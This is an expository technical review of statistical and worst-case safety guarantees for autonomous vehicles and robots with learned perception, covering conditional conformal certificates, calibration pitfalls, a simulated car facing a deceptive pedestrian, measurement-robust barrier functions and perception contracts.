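The conditional certificate is still a marginal guarantee, now averaged over the trusted inference region. If the simulation is deterministic, a 1% failure rate means that the robot always crashes from 1% of the starting states and never from the rest. If low sun blinds the camera at the same junction every morning, a commuter who drives through it may face one of those failing states every day.

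Data alone can't provide a guarantee for each state. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) cites proofs that no finite sample can support a useful guarantee of this kind without assumptions about the distribution. When states vary continuously, almost no calibration run starts at exactly the state in question, and runs from nearby states are informative only if we assume nearby states behave alike.

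An overall bound is also a weak constraint on the failure rate in a small part of the region. If the average failure rate is R, the rate within a part that makes up a share s of the starts can be as high as R/s. For a part with 95% of the starts, that is only 5% above the average, but for a part with 3% it is 33 times the average. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset on which a method calibrated to miss 1% of outcomes was wrong for more than 30% of the compounds that looked promising, which were the only ones the researchers cared about.

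The usual fix, which Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, is to name the important groups in advance and calibrate within each. For a car, the groups might be bands of speed, kinds of lighting or numbers of pedestrians. This leaves fewer samples for each group, which loosens the bounds. With β = 0.00001, 20,000 clean runs certify a failure rate of at most about 0.06% for the whole region. Split equally between ten groups, they certify 0.57% for each, or 0.69% if the designer divides β by ten so that all the bounds hold together. Engineers can run another 20,000 starts for a rare group in a simulator, but they often can't get that many more from recorded road data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) has a similar problem, because its limit on a group's coverage error is divided by the group's share of the data and so is looser for rarer groups.

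Groups can overlap, as "night" and "wet road" do. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that achieves exact coverage in every group of any finite collection, even when the groups overlap. This is useful for calibrating something like a bound on position error, because the bound used on a wet night has to suit both groups. Bounding a failure rate doesn't require the method, because a run on a wet night can be counted in both groups.

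Separate bounds for each group also help when the mix of starts on the road differs from the mix in the sample. Suppose the certified failure rate is 2% at night and 0.5% by day. If 10% of starts are at night, the average bound is 0.65%. On a delivery route with 60% of its starts at night, it is 1.4%, which can be calculated without new simulations. This assumes that the starts within each group stay comparable, an assumption that *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) also makes. If the mix inside the groups changes as well, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a correction that weights each calibration case by how much more or less common it is in deployment than in the sample, but it requires knowing those ratios.

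Statistically, the trusted inference region is just another group. Jin and Ren discuss the older method of calibrating within fixed groups, called Mondrian conformal prediction, and Hu's test does the same with a single group. Hu says the proof follows directly from standard results. The new idea is to define the group by predicted inference quality and to make the robot check it before operating.

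### Using the calibration runs to choose the region

The theorem fails if the designer uses the certifying runs to choose the region. In an extreme case, a flexible score trained on Hu's 20,000 end-to-end runs could memorise the 438 starts that led to crashes and reject exactly those. The remaining 19,562 runs would contain no crashes, and the formula would certify a failure rate of 0.06%. New starts would still lead to crashes about 2% of the time, because the score would not reject the dangerous ones.

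Yu and Liu prevent this by splitting the data three ways. They use one part to train the predictor and the acceptance score, another to fix the candidate thresholds and the targets, and the third only once, for the certificate. Hu also trains the inference score on separate runs.

Some uses of the certifying data are harmless. Suppose the designer rejects the 5% of starts with the lowest scores, using a cut-off set from the calibration starts without looking at which of them crashed. Jin and Ren keep the guarantee valid by calibrating, for each new start the rule accepts, only on the calibration starts that the rule would also have accepted had the two been swapped. With this cut-off, those are the calibration starts that score above it. The method works for any selection rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration data. Its guarantee is an average over calibration samples,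 so it lacks the 1 − β confidence of Hu's theorem.

A designer who looks at the crashes and then picks the most favourable δ or cut-off needs a stronger correction. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its risk is too high, and certifies the settings for which the data reject that hypothesis. The simple correction, which the previous section applied to 20 levels of δ, divides β by the number of candidates. *Learn then Test* also describes *fixed-sequence testing*, which does not divide β. The designer ranks the candidates from most to least promising before seeing the data, tests each in turn at the full β, and stops at the first that fails. This procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most β.

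The natural order for testing values of δ is from high to low. The designer can simulate runs from the largest region and test each level on the runs whose starting value reaches it. The first level must be low enough to leave enough runs. Certifying a failure rate of 1% with β = 0.00001 takes at least 1,146 runs, so a first level with only 500 runs would stop the sequence at once, even if all 500 were safe. In an image-classification experiment with a looser target of 15% errors, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

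The same method can set the cut-off on the inference score. Angelopoulos and Bates choose the lowest acceptance threshold for which the binomial bound meets the target at that threshold and every stricter one. Checking the stricter ones is necessary because rejecting more cases does not always lower the failure rate among the rest. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead handles this by limiting the choice to a grid of thresholds, which adds a penalty that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. For 20,000 runs, the penalty is about 0.7%, ignoring constants, which is as large as the failure rates considered here. If neither δ nor the cut-off is fixed, the designer can calibrate them jointly. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) does this for a pair of thresholds in classification, and Yu and Liu do it over a grid of pairs.

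A designer may also compare several trained filters and keep the one with the best calibration result. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains that this breaks exchangeability, because the calibration cases influenced the choice and the new case did not. Its remedy is to include the new case in the selection, with each possible outcome. This is awkward when the certificate is issued before the robot has met any new case. It is simpler to calibrate the chosen filter on a fresh batch of simulations.

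Choosing the definition of failure after seeing the results can also invalidate the certificate. For example, a designer might see that few runs came within 20 centimetres of the person and decide to certify a 20-centimetre margin instead of only the absence of a collision. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) permits such late choices by using confidence bands that hold for the whole distribution of scores at once. With 20,000 runs and β = 0.00001, the best-known of these, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band, adds about 1.7 percentage points to the observed failure rate. For failure rates below 1%, choosing the margin before seeing the results gives a tighter bound.

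Hu advises designers who miss their target confidence to rerun the test with a larger ε, δ or N, but these changes carry different risks. Accepting a larger ε on the same runs is harmless if β stays fixed, since the procedure already reports the smallest ε that the data support. A larger δ is a new candidate and requires a correction. Adding runs until the result is good enough is also a problem, because a designer who checks after every batch has many chances to stop when the result is good by luck. An *anytime-valid* bound, which holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, avoids this problem but is somewhat wider. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives one for the average loss on accepted cases.

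### Longer journeys

The certificate covers one run, from an accepted start to the time limit, which was 10 seconds in Hu's experiment. For longer operation, Hu suggests repeating the check as the robot goes along, but the theorem does not cover repeated checks.

One reason is that risk accumulates. A ten-minute drive contains 60 windows of 10 seconds. If each window had a 1% probability of an accident, the probability of at least one during the drive could be as high as 60%, and would be about 45% if the windows were independent.

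The 1% failure rate may not hold after the first window. The certificate assumes starts drawn at random from the trusted inference region, but the second window begins wherever the first one ended. The filter may have spent those 10 seconds holding the car close to the boundary of the safe set, where errors in the learned safety value matter most, and the person will have reacted to the car. Angelopoulos and Bates give a theorem showing that when the calibration data and the new case come from different distributions, the guarantee can weaken by up to twice the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A distance of 0.05 could raise a 1% failure rate to 11%. They add that nobody knows the distance exactly in practice.

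Rejecting in the middle of a run is also harder than rejecting at the start. If the inference score turns negative when the car is 12 metres from the person and still moving fast, the fallback takes over in a worse situation than those where engineers measured f.

Engineers can avoid these problems by certifying whole journeys. They simulate N journeys, including the repeated checks, handovers and fallback manoeuvres, count those with an accident, and apply the binomial bound. This bounds the total risk directly, without r or f. The certificate is also end-to-end again, now covering the filter, the inference score and the fallback together. Simulating 20,000 ten-minute journeys takes as much simulated time as 1.2 million of Hu's runs.

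## A simulated car and a deceptive pedestrian: how much conditioning gained

Hu tested both certificates on one simulated scenario, the road crossing with 18 state variables. With the same δ and the same number of runs, the conditional certificate lowered the certified failure rate from 2.66% to 0.79%, a large gain for a small change in procedure. However, the published counts suggest that the inference score removed more than inference failures, and the total risk depends on a fallback that the experiment did not include.

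### The scenario

Seven of the 18 variables are physical, five for the car and two for the person's position. The other eleven are probabilities, two for the person's class (on foot or on a Segway) and nine for possible destinations along the edge of the road. The car fails if it hits the person or leaves the road, and a run lasts at most 10 seconds.

The car updates its belief with Bayes' theorem each time the person moves. In the five-variable version of the scenario, Hu and colleagues gave each class a bell-shaped likelihood centred on the middle of its speed range, 0 metres per second for a pedestrian and −4 for a Segway rider. A crossing speed of −2 metres per second is equally far from both centres, so observing it does not change the car's belief about the person's class.

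The opponent in the larger scenario learned to deceive through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. One neural network learned to keep the car safe while another learned to make it fail, and both received the car's belief as an input. Hu reports that the opponent keeps this belief close to uniform. A near-uniform belief makes the car more cautious, but to cause an inference failure, the opponent has to make the car discard a true hypothesis. A Segway rider could do this by travelling at walking pace until the car stops considering Segways, then accelerating.

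The car can recover from this kind of surprise. In one demonstration by Hu and colleagues, the car initially assigned a probability of 0.92 to a destination that did not involve crossing and 0.01 to each of the others, below the threshold of 0.05. The person crossed anyway, and later turned abruptly towards a destination the car had discarded. The car corrected its belief in time and got through safely. From the same start, a filter that used only the most probable hypothesis collided after 6.2 seconds, and one that permanently dropped unlikely hypotheses collided after 6.7 seconds. A fully pessimistic filter stopped the car and ran out of time.

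### Filters with and without beliefs

Hu first compared the belief-space filter with one that uses only the physical state and guards against every hypothesis. In 1,000 random runs against the trained opponent, the belief-space filter stayed safe in 94.3% and the physical-state filter in 77.7%. Hu reports task completion rates of 99.8% and 37.6%, respectively.

A "completed" run seems to be any run that did not time out, including one that ended in a crash. Completion can't mean reaching the destination safely, since 99.8% is higher than the share of safe runs. The figures also closely match Hu and colleagues' 2023 results for the same scenario, where subtraction gives timeout rates of 0.2% with the belief-space filter and 62.3% with the other. By the 2023 figures, the car finished in time and without an accident in 94.1% of runs with the belief-space filter and 15.4% with the other, which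 is an even bigger difference than the one between the completion rates.

The more pessimistic filter had more accidents here, though it had none in the five-variable version. Errors in the learned safety value and starts where an accident was unavoidable may explain some of these accidents, but excessive caution can also cause accidents. In a separate intersection scenario, Hu and colleagues saw the pessimistic policy overreact to another car and drive off the road.

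The 94.3% also appears to come from runs in which inference could not fail, because it matches the 2023 result for an opponent that the simulator held to the inferred set. The 2023 failure rates for other opponents look quite different:

| Opponent | Belief-space filter | Filter without beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the belief, held to the inferred set | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Exploits the belief, unrestricted | 36.4% | 8.1% |
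| Adversarial, but ignores the belief | 1% | 7.4% |
| Walks unsteadily towards a goal | 0.5% | 5.2% |

The belief-space filter is safer in three of the four rows, but much more dangerous against an unrestricted deceiver. A designer who chose it because of its 94.3% result, compared with 77.7%, would be assuming that inference never fails. A certificate for this filter therefore has to include runs in which inference fails.

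### The two certificates

The certification runs did include inference failures. For each certificate, Hu simulated 20,000 runs with δ = 0.1 and β = 0.00001.

| | End-to-end | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs with an inference failure | 338 | 101 |
| Unsafe runs with correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| All unsafe runs | 438 | 107 |
| Certified safe rate | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Even with δ raised to 0.7, the end-to-end certificate reached only 98.7%. Hu reports that the conditional certificate was one to two percentage points higher than the end-to-end one at low to moderate values of δ.

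Hu also compared how often the two systems decline to operate when both must meet the same certified failure rate. The conditional system rejected starts at about the rate the inference score flags them, which was 4.67% on the score's test set. The end-to-end system needed a much higher δ to match the bound and rejected far more starts. This is probably the more useful comparison for an operator, because each rejection means a driver has to take over or the car has to switch to a slower filter.

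### Which failures the score removed

The rates in this part are calculated from the counts above and the 475 end-to-end runs that had an inference failure; they are not Hu's own. Of those 475 runs, 338 (71%) became unsafe, compared with 100 (0.5%) of the 19,525 runs with correct inference.

These conditions favour a conditional certificate. Hu expects it to outperform the end-to-end one when wrong inference accounts for most accidents, and here 77% of the accidents involved an inference failure. For a new system, Hu suggests first calibrating the inference module separately to check that its failures are rare enough for the method to be worthwhile.

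The score removed controller failures as well as inference failures. Controller failures, which are crashes with correct inference, fell from about 100 to 6 per 20,000 runs, a drop far too large to be chance. That reduction of 94 accounts for 28% of the 331 accidents that disappeared. If the conditional sample had still contained 100 controller failures, it would have had 201 unsafe runs, and the certified failure rate would have been about 1.3% instead of 0.79%.

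The score was also far from perfect at the task Hu trained it for. If inference failures in the trusted region lead to accidents as often as they do elsewhere, the 101 accidents imply about 142 inference failures among the accepted runs. The score would then have removed only about 70% of all inference failures. Even so, the observed failure rate in the trusted region was 0.54%, close to the 0.51% expected from a perfect score that removed every inference failure and nothing else. The score also happened to remove some controller failures, which made up for the inference failures it missed.

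The most likely reason is that the same starting states are hard for both components. When the pedestrian is close and the car is moving fast, the belief has little time to settle, and a small error in the learned safety value can use up the margin. A classifier that learns to avoid such states will remove both kinds of failure.

The labels may also have contributed. If the simulator stops a run when the car crashes, nothing the pedestrian does afterwards can count as an inference failure. Some starts would then get the label "inference correct" only because the crash came first, while nearly identical starts got the opposite label. The classifier would tend to reject both groups.

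In either case, the score works partly as a general detector of dangerous starts. That is good for safety, but it weakens the evidence for Hu's explanation that the gain comes from not confusing rare inference failures with errors of the filter. A score trained directly on accidents might have done just as well. Rerunning the rejected starts with a perfect estimator would show how many the filter fails on by itself.

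### What happens at the rejected starts

A fair comparison must include the starts rejected for their inference score. Both systems reject starts with a safety value below 0.1, so those cancel out. For the rest, the total-risk formula from the previous section gives the following results, which again are not Hu's.

In total, 4.67% of starts were rejected, and the certified failure rate on the others was 0.79%. The total risk stays below the end-to-end bound of 2.66% only if the fallback fails in fewer than about 41% of the rejected starts. If every rejection counted as a failure, the total would be about 5.4%, twice that bound.

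The rejected starts are the worst ones, and the observed failure rates imply that the ordinary filter would have an accident from about 36% of them. Rejecting them improves safety only if the fallback fails less often than that, so a fallback that fails 41% of the time is not good enough.

Hu suggests falling back on a conservative filter that ignores beliefs, and the 2023 table allows a rough estimate of the resulting risk. If such a filter failed in 8.1% of the rejected starts, as it did against the unrestricted deceiver, the total risk would be about 1.1%. At 22.3%, its worst result in the table, the total would be about 1.8%. Both are well below 2.66%, so the conditional certificate probably reduces the total risk in this scenario.

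The main reason for doubt is that those failure rates come from random starts. At a rejected start, the car may be in a position that is safe only if the person is on foot. A filter that also guards against Segways may then have no safe action left, and switching to it does not give the car more room to brake. So the backup filter may lack the certificate it needs for many of these starts.

The 4.67% rejection rate may also be too high for starts inside the safe set. The score misclassified 0.92% of the starts in its test set, so inference must have failed in at least 3.75% of them, compared with only 2.4% of runs in the end-to-end sample. The difference is too large to be sampling noise, so the test set probably had a different mix of starts, perhaps including some with safety values below 0.1. If the rejection rate inside the safe set were 3%, for example, the fallback could fail in up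 to 63% of rejected starts before the total risk exceeded the end-to-end bound. If the fallback always failed, the total risk would be 3.8%.

### The cost of the inference score

Hu's claim that the conditional test needs no more samples than the end-to-end one is true of the certification step, which takes 20,000 runs either way. But training the inference score took another million simulated runs, and testing it took 200,000 more. The training runs alone are 50 times the certification sample and amount to up to 116 days of simulated driving.

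Adding those million runs to the end-to-end certificate would not have closed the gap. If the observed failure rate had stayed at about 2.2%, the certified bound would have been about 2.25%, because a larger sample can't push the bound below the system's true failure rate. The extra runs were valuable because they showed where the failures occurred.

The end-to-end method could also have used the million runs to retrain the safety value, as Lin and Bansal do. A fairer test would give both methods the same runs.

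A million runs take little computing time in a simulator this simple. The number of runs would matter more with realistic camera images, or if changing the estimator or filter meant training the score again. Collecting the same data on real roads would take nearly 2,800 hours of close encounters with people trying to cause a crash.

Hu replies that designers could instead use confidence signals from existing predictors, such as those built on transformers (the neural network design behind language models). Tuning one cut-off on an existing signal should take far fewer runs than training a classifier. Developers of these predictors are also working on better confidence estimates. For example, *TrajFlow* (2025) presents a motion predictor that scores its confidence in each predicted path, and adds a ranking term to the training to make those scores better calibrated.

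Many current predictors forecast a pedestrian's future position as a bell-shaped distribution, and a 90% confidence region should contain the true position 90% of the time. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) write in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* that, to their knowledge, nobody has evaluated the confidence levels of most leading predictors of this type. They also explain that the usual training objective rewards the network for bringing its central prediction closer to the true position, which is often easier than learning the right amount of uncertainty. As a result, the network may produce regions that are much too small or much too large.

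The review *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) concludes that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new, complex or interactive ones. If an inference score had this pattern, the robot would reject ordinary crossings it could handle and accept some unusual ones it couldn't.

A spread-out belief rules out very little, so even well-calibrated confidence may be the wrong signal. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter guards against all nine destinations when they are equally likely, but it has stopped guarding against the Segway if the car is 96% sure that the person is on foot. A score that rejected low confidence would reject the first case and accept the second, although only the second could produce an inference failure at the next step. The designer needs a signal of whether the confidence is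 justified, which is harder to get.

The belief can also change quickly after the robot has checked it. When Hu and colleagues connected their filter to Motion Transformer, a transformer-based predictor, they found that small deviations by the other driver could dramatically shift the predictions within a short time. The initial confidence value may therefore be a poor guide to the next 10 seconds.

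A poor confidence signal would make a conditional certificate less useful, but not false. The improvement from 2.66% to 0.79% came from a classifier trained on a million runs, so it does not show what an off-the-shelf confidence value would achieve.

### One scenario and one opponent

All the certification results come from one road, one car and one fixed opponent. The 2023 table shows that the choice of opponent matters a great deal, and the one in the certification runs seems to have been fairly mild. Only 2.2% of runs in the end-to-end sample were unsafe, while the unrestricted deceiver of 2023 caused failures in 36.4% of runs.

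Part of the difference must come from the starts, since the 2023 runs did not exclude those with low safety values. But the filter failed from only 5.7% of random starts against the opponent restricted to the inferred set, so failure can have been unavoidable from only a few of them. The rest of the gap suggests that the certification opponent violated the inference hypothesis less often than the 2023 deceiver, or exploited the violations less well. Neither certificate covers an opponent as effective as the 2023 deceiver.

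The opponent also had no incentive to fool the inference score, since Hu describes its training as part of the game against the filter, and the score only affects whether the car accepts a start. A person who knew about the check could behave normally until the car had accepted the interaction, then begin the deception. It is not known how much this would raise the failure rate. Ordinary pedestrians are unlikely to try it, but the conditional certificate also offers less benefit with them. If the filter fails in 0.5% of runs against someone who walks unsteadily towards a goal, removing every inference failure can lower the rate by at most half a percentage point.

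There appears to be no independent replication yet. Wang and colleagues, whose tutorial Hu co-authored, compare ways of computing safety values on two vehicle benchmarks, but they do not study the reliability of inference. Hu plans to try the conditional certificate with more complex inference modules, including transformers. Hu and colleagues have already run the belief-space filter with a transformer, in a demonstration at a single intersection, without a certificate. The state had 200 variables, of which eight were physical and 192 described the 64 paths that Motion Transformer predicted for the other car.

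Hu's experiment did not involve a physical robot either. The simulated car has to infer what kind of road user the person is and where they are going. It does not have to find the person in a camera image or cope with a parked van blocking the view, both of which Hu and colleagues left to future work. The results therefore apply to wrong beliefs about people's intentions, not to errors in measuring where people are.

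## Worst-case proofs: bounding the estimator's error and building the bound into the filter

For errors in measuring position and speed, engineers can assess the two modules separately with proofs instead of accident counts. They first prove that the control loop stays safe for every estimation error up to some bound, then show that the estimator's errors stay within that bound. This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a long-established way of checking software in parts, in which the proof for one component assumes something about another and a separate argument has to guarantee that assumption.

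The bound also gives a rule for classifying accidents. If the system becomes unsafe while the error is within the bound, the accident is a controller failure, because either the control proof or one of its other assumptions, such as one about the brakes, is wrong. If the error exceeds the bound, the estimator has failed its specification and the proof no longer applies.

### A braking filter with room for error

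Much of this work uses a *control barrier function*, a function B of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits an action only if

(rate of change of B) + λB ≥ 0,

where λ is a positive constant. The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal.

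Take the earlier car, which can brake at 5 metres per second squared and has to stop before a line s metres ahead. At speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so B = s − v²/10 is the distance to spare. Let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Then s changes at the rate −v, and v²/10 changes at the rate vu/5. With λ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

−v − vu/5 + B ≥ 0, which means u ≤ 5B/v − 5.

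At 10 metres per second and 12 metres from the line, B is 2 metres, and the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder. At 10 metres from the line, B is zero, and it must brake as hard as it can.

Now suppose the car has only an estimate of s, which may be wrong by up to e metres. If the estimate is 10 metres and the true distance is 9, full braking comes too late and the car reaches the line at 3.2 metres per second. The remedy is to subtract the largest amount by which the left-hand side could be too high. Here that amount is e, because s appears only in B. Writing B̂ for the value of B computed from the estimate, the filter requires

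u ≤ 5(B̂ − e)/v − 5.

As long as the error stays within e, any action that passes this test also satisfies the original condition at the true state, so the original safety proof still works. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced this kind of filter. At 10 metres per second, the example gives these values:

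| Error bound e | Estimated distance at which braking must begin | Braking required at an estimated 12 m | Estimated distance at which full braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 20 m | 4.0 m/s² | 10 m |
| 0.5 m | 20.5 m | 4.25 m/s² | 10.5 m |
| 1 m | 21 m | 4.5 m/s² | 11 m |
| 2 m | 22 m | 5.0 m/s² | 12 m |

Full braking has to begin one metre earlier for each metre of possible error in the estimated distance. Speed errors have a larger effect, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If the estimated speed is 10 metres per second and the true speed may be 1 metre per second higher, full braking has to begin at a distance of 12.1 metres instead of 10. A possible error of 2 metres per second raises this to 14.4 metres. At an estimated speed of 30 metres per second, a possible error of 1 metre per second adds 6.1 metres.

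To apply the rule for sorting accidents, suppose e is 1 metre and the car begins full braking at an estimated 11 metres from the line. If the true distance is 10.5 metres but the wet road limits deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the car crosses the line at 4 metres per second. This is a controller failure, because the estimate was within its bound. If the road is dry but the true distance is 9.5 metres, the car crosses at 2.2 metres per second. This is an inference failure, because the estimate was off by 1.5 metres, which is more than e.

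Dean and colleagues also used the method in reverse, to work out how much error a learned perception model may make, and tested the method on a simulated Segway. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested it on a real Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. They combined the method with backup sets, a technique for constructing the safe set.

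### Filtering a whole set of possible states

An error within the bound can still leave this filter without any permitted action. Suppose the car is 10.5 metres from the line at 10 metres per second, with e = 1 metre, and the estimate drops to 9.5 metres. The filter now requires braking at 5.75 metres per second squared, which the car cannot do. More generally, Rober, Rose and How (2026) point out in *GUARDIAN* that no valid measurement-robust barrier function exists once the estimation error exceeds some threshold.

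*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a *robust control barrier function* that does not require the designer to know the size of the error. Engineers can always build one from an ordinary barrier function. For large errors, however, the guarantee covers only an enlarged version of the safe set. In the braking example, the car is guaranteed to stop within some distance beyond the line, so it could still hit someone standing there.

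Yet in the example the car is not in trouble. It is 10.5 metres from the line, and full braking will stop it in 10. Full braking is also the best action at every other distance consistent with the estimate, so the filter doesn't need to know which one is true. GUARDIAN, a filter for systems whose state estimator is a neural network, relies on this idea. It repeats four steps while the system runs:

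1. It takes the current observation and assumes that noise or an attacker has changed each value in it by at most a fixed amount.
2. A neural-network verification program calculates upper and lower limits on the estimator's output for every observation within that range.
3. The filter widens these limits by the estimator's maximum error on undisturbed observations. This gives a box that contains the true state.
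4. For the proposed action, the filter finds the lowest safety value that could follow from any state in the box under any disturbance. If that value is zero or more, the action passes. Otherwise the filter chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

The theorem guarantees that a system that starts in the safe set stays there if two assumptions hold. Near the edge of the safe set, there must be one direction of control that is safe for every state in the box, and the box must be small enough for this to apply. The second assumption has to be checked while the system runs. The theorem also covers cases where no action could keep the worst state in the box safe. For example, if the box spans 8.5 to 10.5 metres, a car at 8.5 metres could not stop in time, but the true state was safe a moment ago and the action keeps it safe.

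Rober and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated aircraft that taxied at 5 metres per second while an attacker altered its camera images. The aircraft stayed on the runway with the filter but left it without. For about three metres of the run, the box extended beyond the safe set, and the filter commanded the sharpest right turn available. They then simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the same observations, and all stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds to compute, about a third of the 0.1 seconds between control decisions.

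In a second test, a simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the attack caused larger errors in some places than in others. The boxes grew where the errors were larger, and the filter became more cautious only there. All GUARDIAN runs stayed safe, while an ordinary reachability filter let some vehicles leave the permitted area. Each step took only 0.004 seconds to compute because the network was smaller.

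A third test compared GUARDIAN with the barrier functions on a system with a single state variable. Given the same limits on the state, the measurement-robust barrier function kept the system further from the boundary than necessary. With twice the noise, that barrier function's optimisation problem had no solution, while GUARDIAN still kept the system safe.

The taxiing images were only 8 by 16 pixels, far smaller than a normal camera's, and verification takes more computation as the network grows. The filter also requires an exact safety value, which limits it to systems with few state variables.

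The verification in step 2 bounds how far a disturbance of known size can move the network's output, but it does not show that the undisturbed output was correct. If the network mistakes a shadow for the centreline without any attack, only the allowance in step 3 can cover the error. That allowance comes from testing the trained network, so the proof for the loop still depends on how the estimator performed in those tests.

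### Going around an obstacle

Often no single action is safe for every state in the box. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether it is slightly left or slightly right of a post may need to steer left in one case and right in the other. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) tested GUARDIAN on a task like this, where GUARDIAN's assumptions do not hold. Some runs ended in a collision, and in many others the robot failed to get past the obstacle in time. Filters that evaluate the safety condition only at the estimate do not get stuck in this way, but they tend to allow more collisions as the estimation error grows.

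Rober and colleagues propose a compromise that splits the barrier condition into two parts. The filter uses the worst value over the box for the part that does not depend on the action, and only the estimate for the part that does, so it can commit to one side of the obstacle. After choosing an action, it can calculate how much lower the action-dependent part could be at another state in the box. If the condition still holds after subtracting that amount, the action is certified. Otherwise, that step has no guarantee. In the braking example with an error only in distance, the action-dependent part does not depend on distance, so every permitted action is certified.

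The worst-case search takes time and can still be too cautious, so a second version replaces it with a neural network. The network receives the estimate and the error bound, and outputs the amount to subtract from the condition. It first learns to imitate the search. Further training on simulated runs then penalises entering the obstacle, departing from the controller's proposal and subtracting more than safety requires. This version has no formal guarantee, because the network may subtract too little in a situation unlike its training runs.

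Rober and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, using 1,000 runs for each setting. These are the results at an error level of 0.3, which in a simpler version of the task meant position errors of up to 0.3 metres:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
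| Robust barrier function, adaptive version | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| One action for the whole box | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case in one part only | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned version | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

On this task, the filter that requires one action for the whole box was as safe as the learned filter and only slightly slower to reach the goal, so the learned filter's main advantage is that it needs about an eightieth of the computing time. On the simpler planar task, the whole-box filters were noticeably slower to reach the goal. Neither comparison included the original measurement-robust barrier function.

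Zero unsafe runs out of 1,000 is weaker evidence than a proof. By the binomial formula used for the end-to-end certificate, it supports a failure rate of at most 1.14%, and only for errors like those in the simulation. These runs are the only evidence for the learned filter. The version with the worst-case search can certify individual actions, but the reported results include only its collisions and not how often its actions passed the check.

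They also tried the learned filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of how far it had moved. That estimate fell short of the true distance by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot collided in three of ten trials with an ordinary barrier function and in none of ten with the learned filter. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen under the same filter by chance about one time in five. The recorded positions are stronger evidence than the collision counts, because they show how the estimation errors led to the collisions. But the researchers had set the filter's error bound to cover both the added error and the growing drift, and a robot in ordinary use would need some other source for that bound.

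### Perception contracts

A designer can also start with an existing controller and work out how much error it tolerates. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second always brakes fully once the estimated distance falls to 12 metres. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it stays safe as long as the estimate is never more than 2 metres too long. Engineers can then test the camera system against that figure. Perception contracts, which Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) developed in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, are based on this idea.

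A contract assigns to each true state a set of acceptable estimates, and it has to meet two conditions. *Correctness* means that the loop stays safe whichever acceptable estimate the controller receives. *Conformance* means that the real estimator always produces an acceptable one. Hsieh and colleagues construct such a contract in five steps:

1. Choose a property that the loop keeps under perfect perception. For a car in a lane, they require that its tracking error, which combines distance from the lane centre and heading, never increase from one step to the next.
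2. Divide the states into cells and fit a straight-line relationship between true and estimated values in each. This allows for consistent bias in the estimator.
3. In each cell, find the smallest deviation from the fitted value that would make the controller violate the property. The tolerance is just below that.
4. Check the controller's program code with a verification tool, allowing the estimate to take any value within the tolerance.
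5. Measure on test images how often the real estimator stays within the tolerance.

The first four steps establish correctness by calculation, while the fifth measures conformance only on a sample. Hsieh and colleagues warn that the share of acceptable estimates is not the probability that the system is safe, because the test images may not resemble what the car will encounter.

They applied the method to a simulated car that used LaneNet, a neural network for finding lane markings. With the finest division into cells, more than 90% of estimates conformed in several cells, but very few did in a band of cells that included the centre of the lane. A perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so any wrong estimate increases it, and the tolerance shrinks to zero. A slight steering mistake in the middle of the lane therefore violates the contract even though it is harmless. The camera had little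 to do with the low conformance, and the band moved to other cells when the researchers defined tracking error differently. The same pattern appeared with a simulated robot that drives between rows of crops.

Whether an estimate counts as an inference failure depends partly on the property the designer chose to prove. Many contract violations may be like the harmless inference failures in Hu's experiment, so counting them is a poor measure of how dangerous an estimator is.

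### Removing the conditions that break the proof

When the estimator performs badly in certain light or weather, a contract with a tolerance wide enough to include its errors may be too wide for the safety proof. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) solves this by removing the worst environments from the safety claim. Its algorithm fits a contract to sampled data, calculates every state the system could reach under any estimates the contract allows, and checks whether all those states meet the safety requirement. If only some do, it splits the set of starting states, drops the environments with large errors and repeats. It stops when the proof succeeds or when it finds a set of starting states from which the system must fail.

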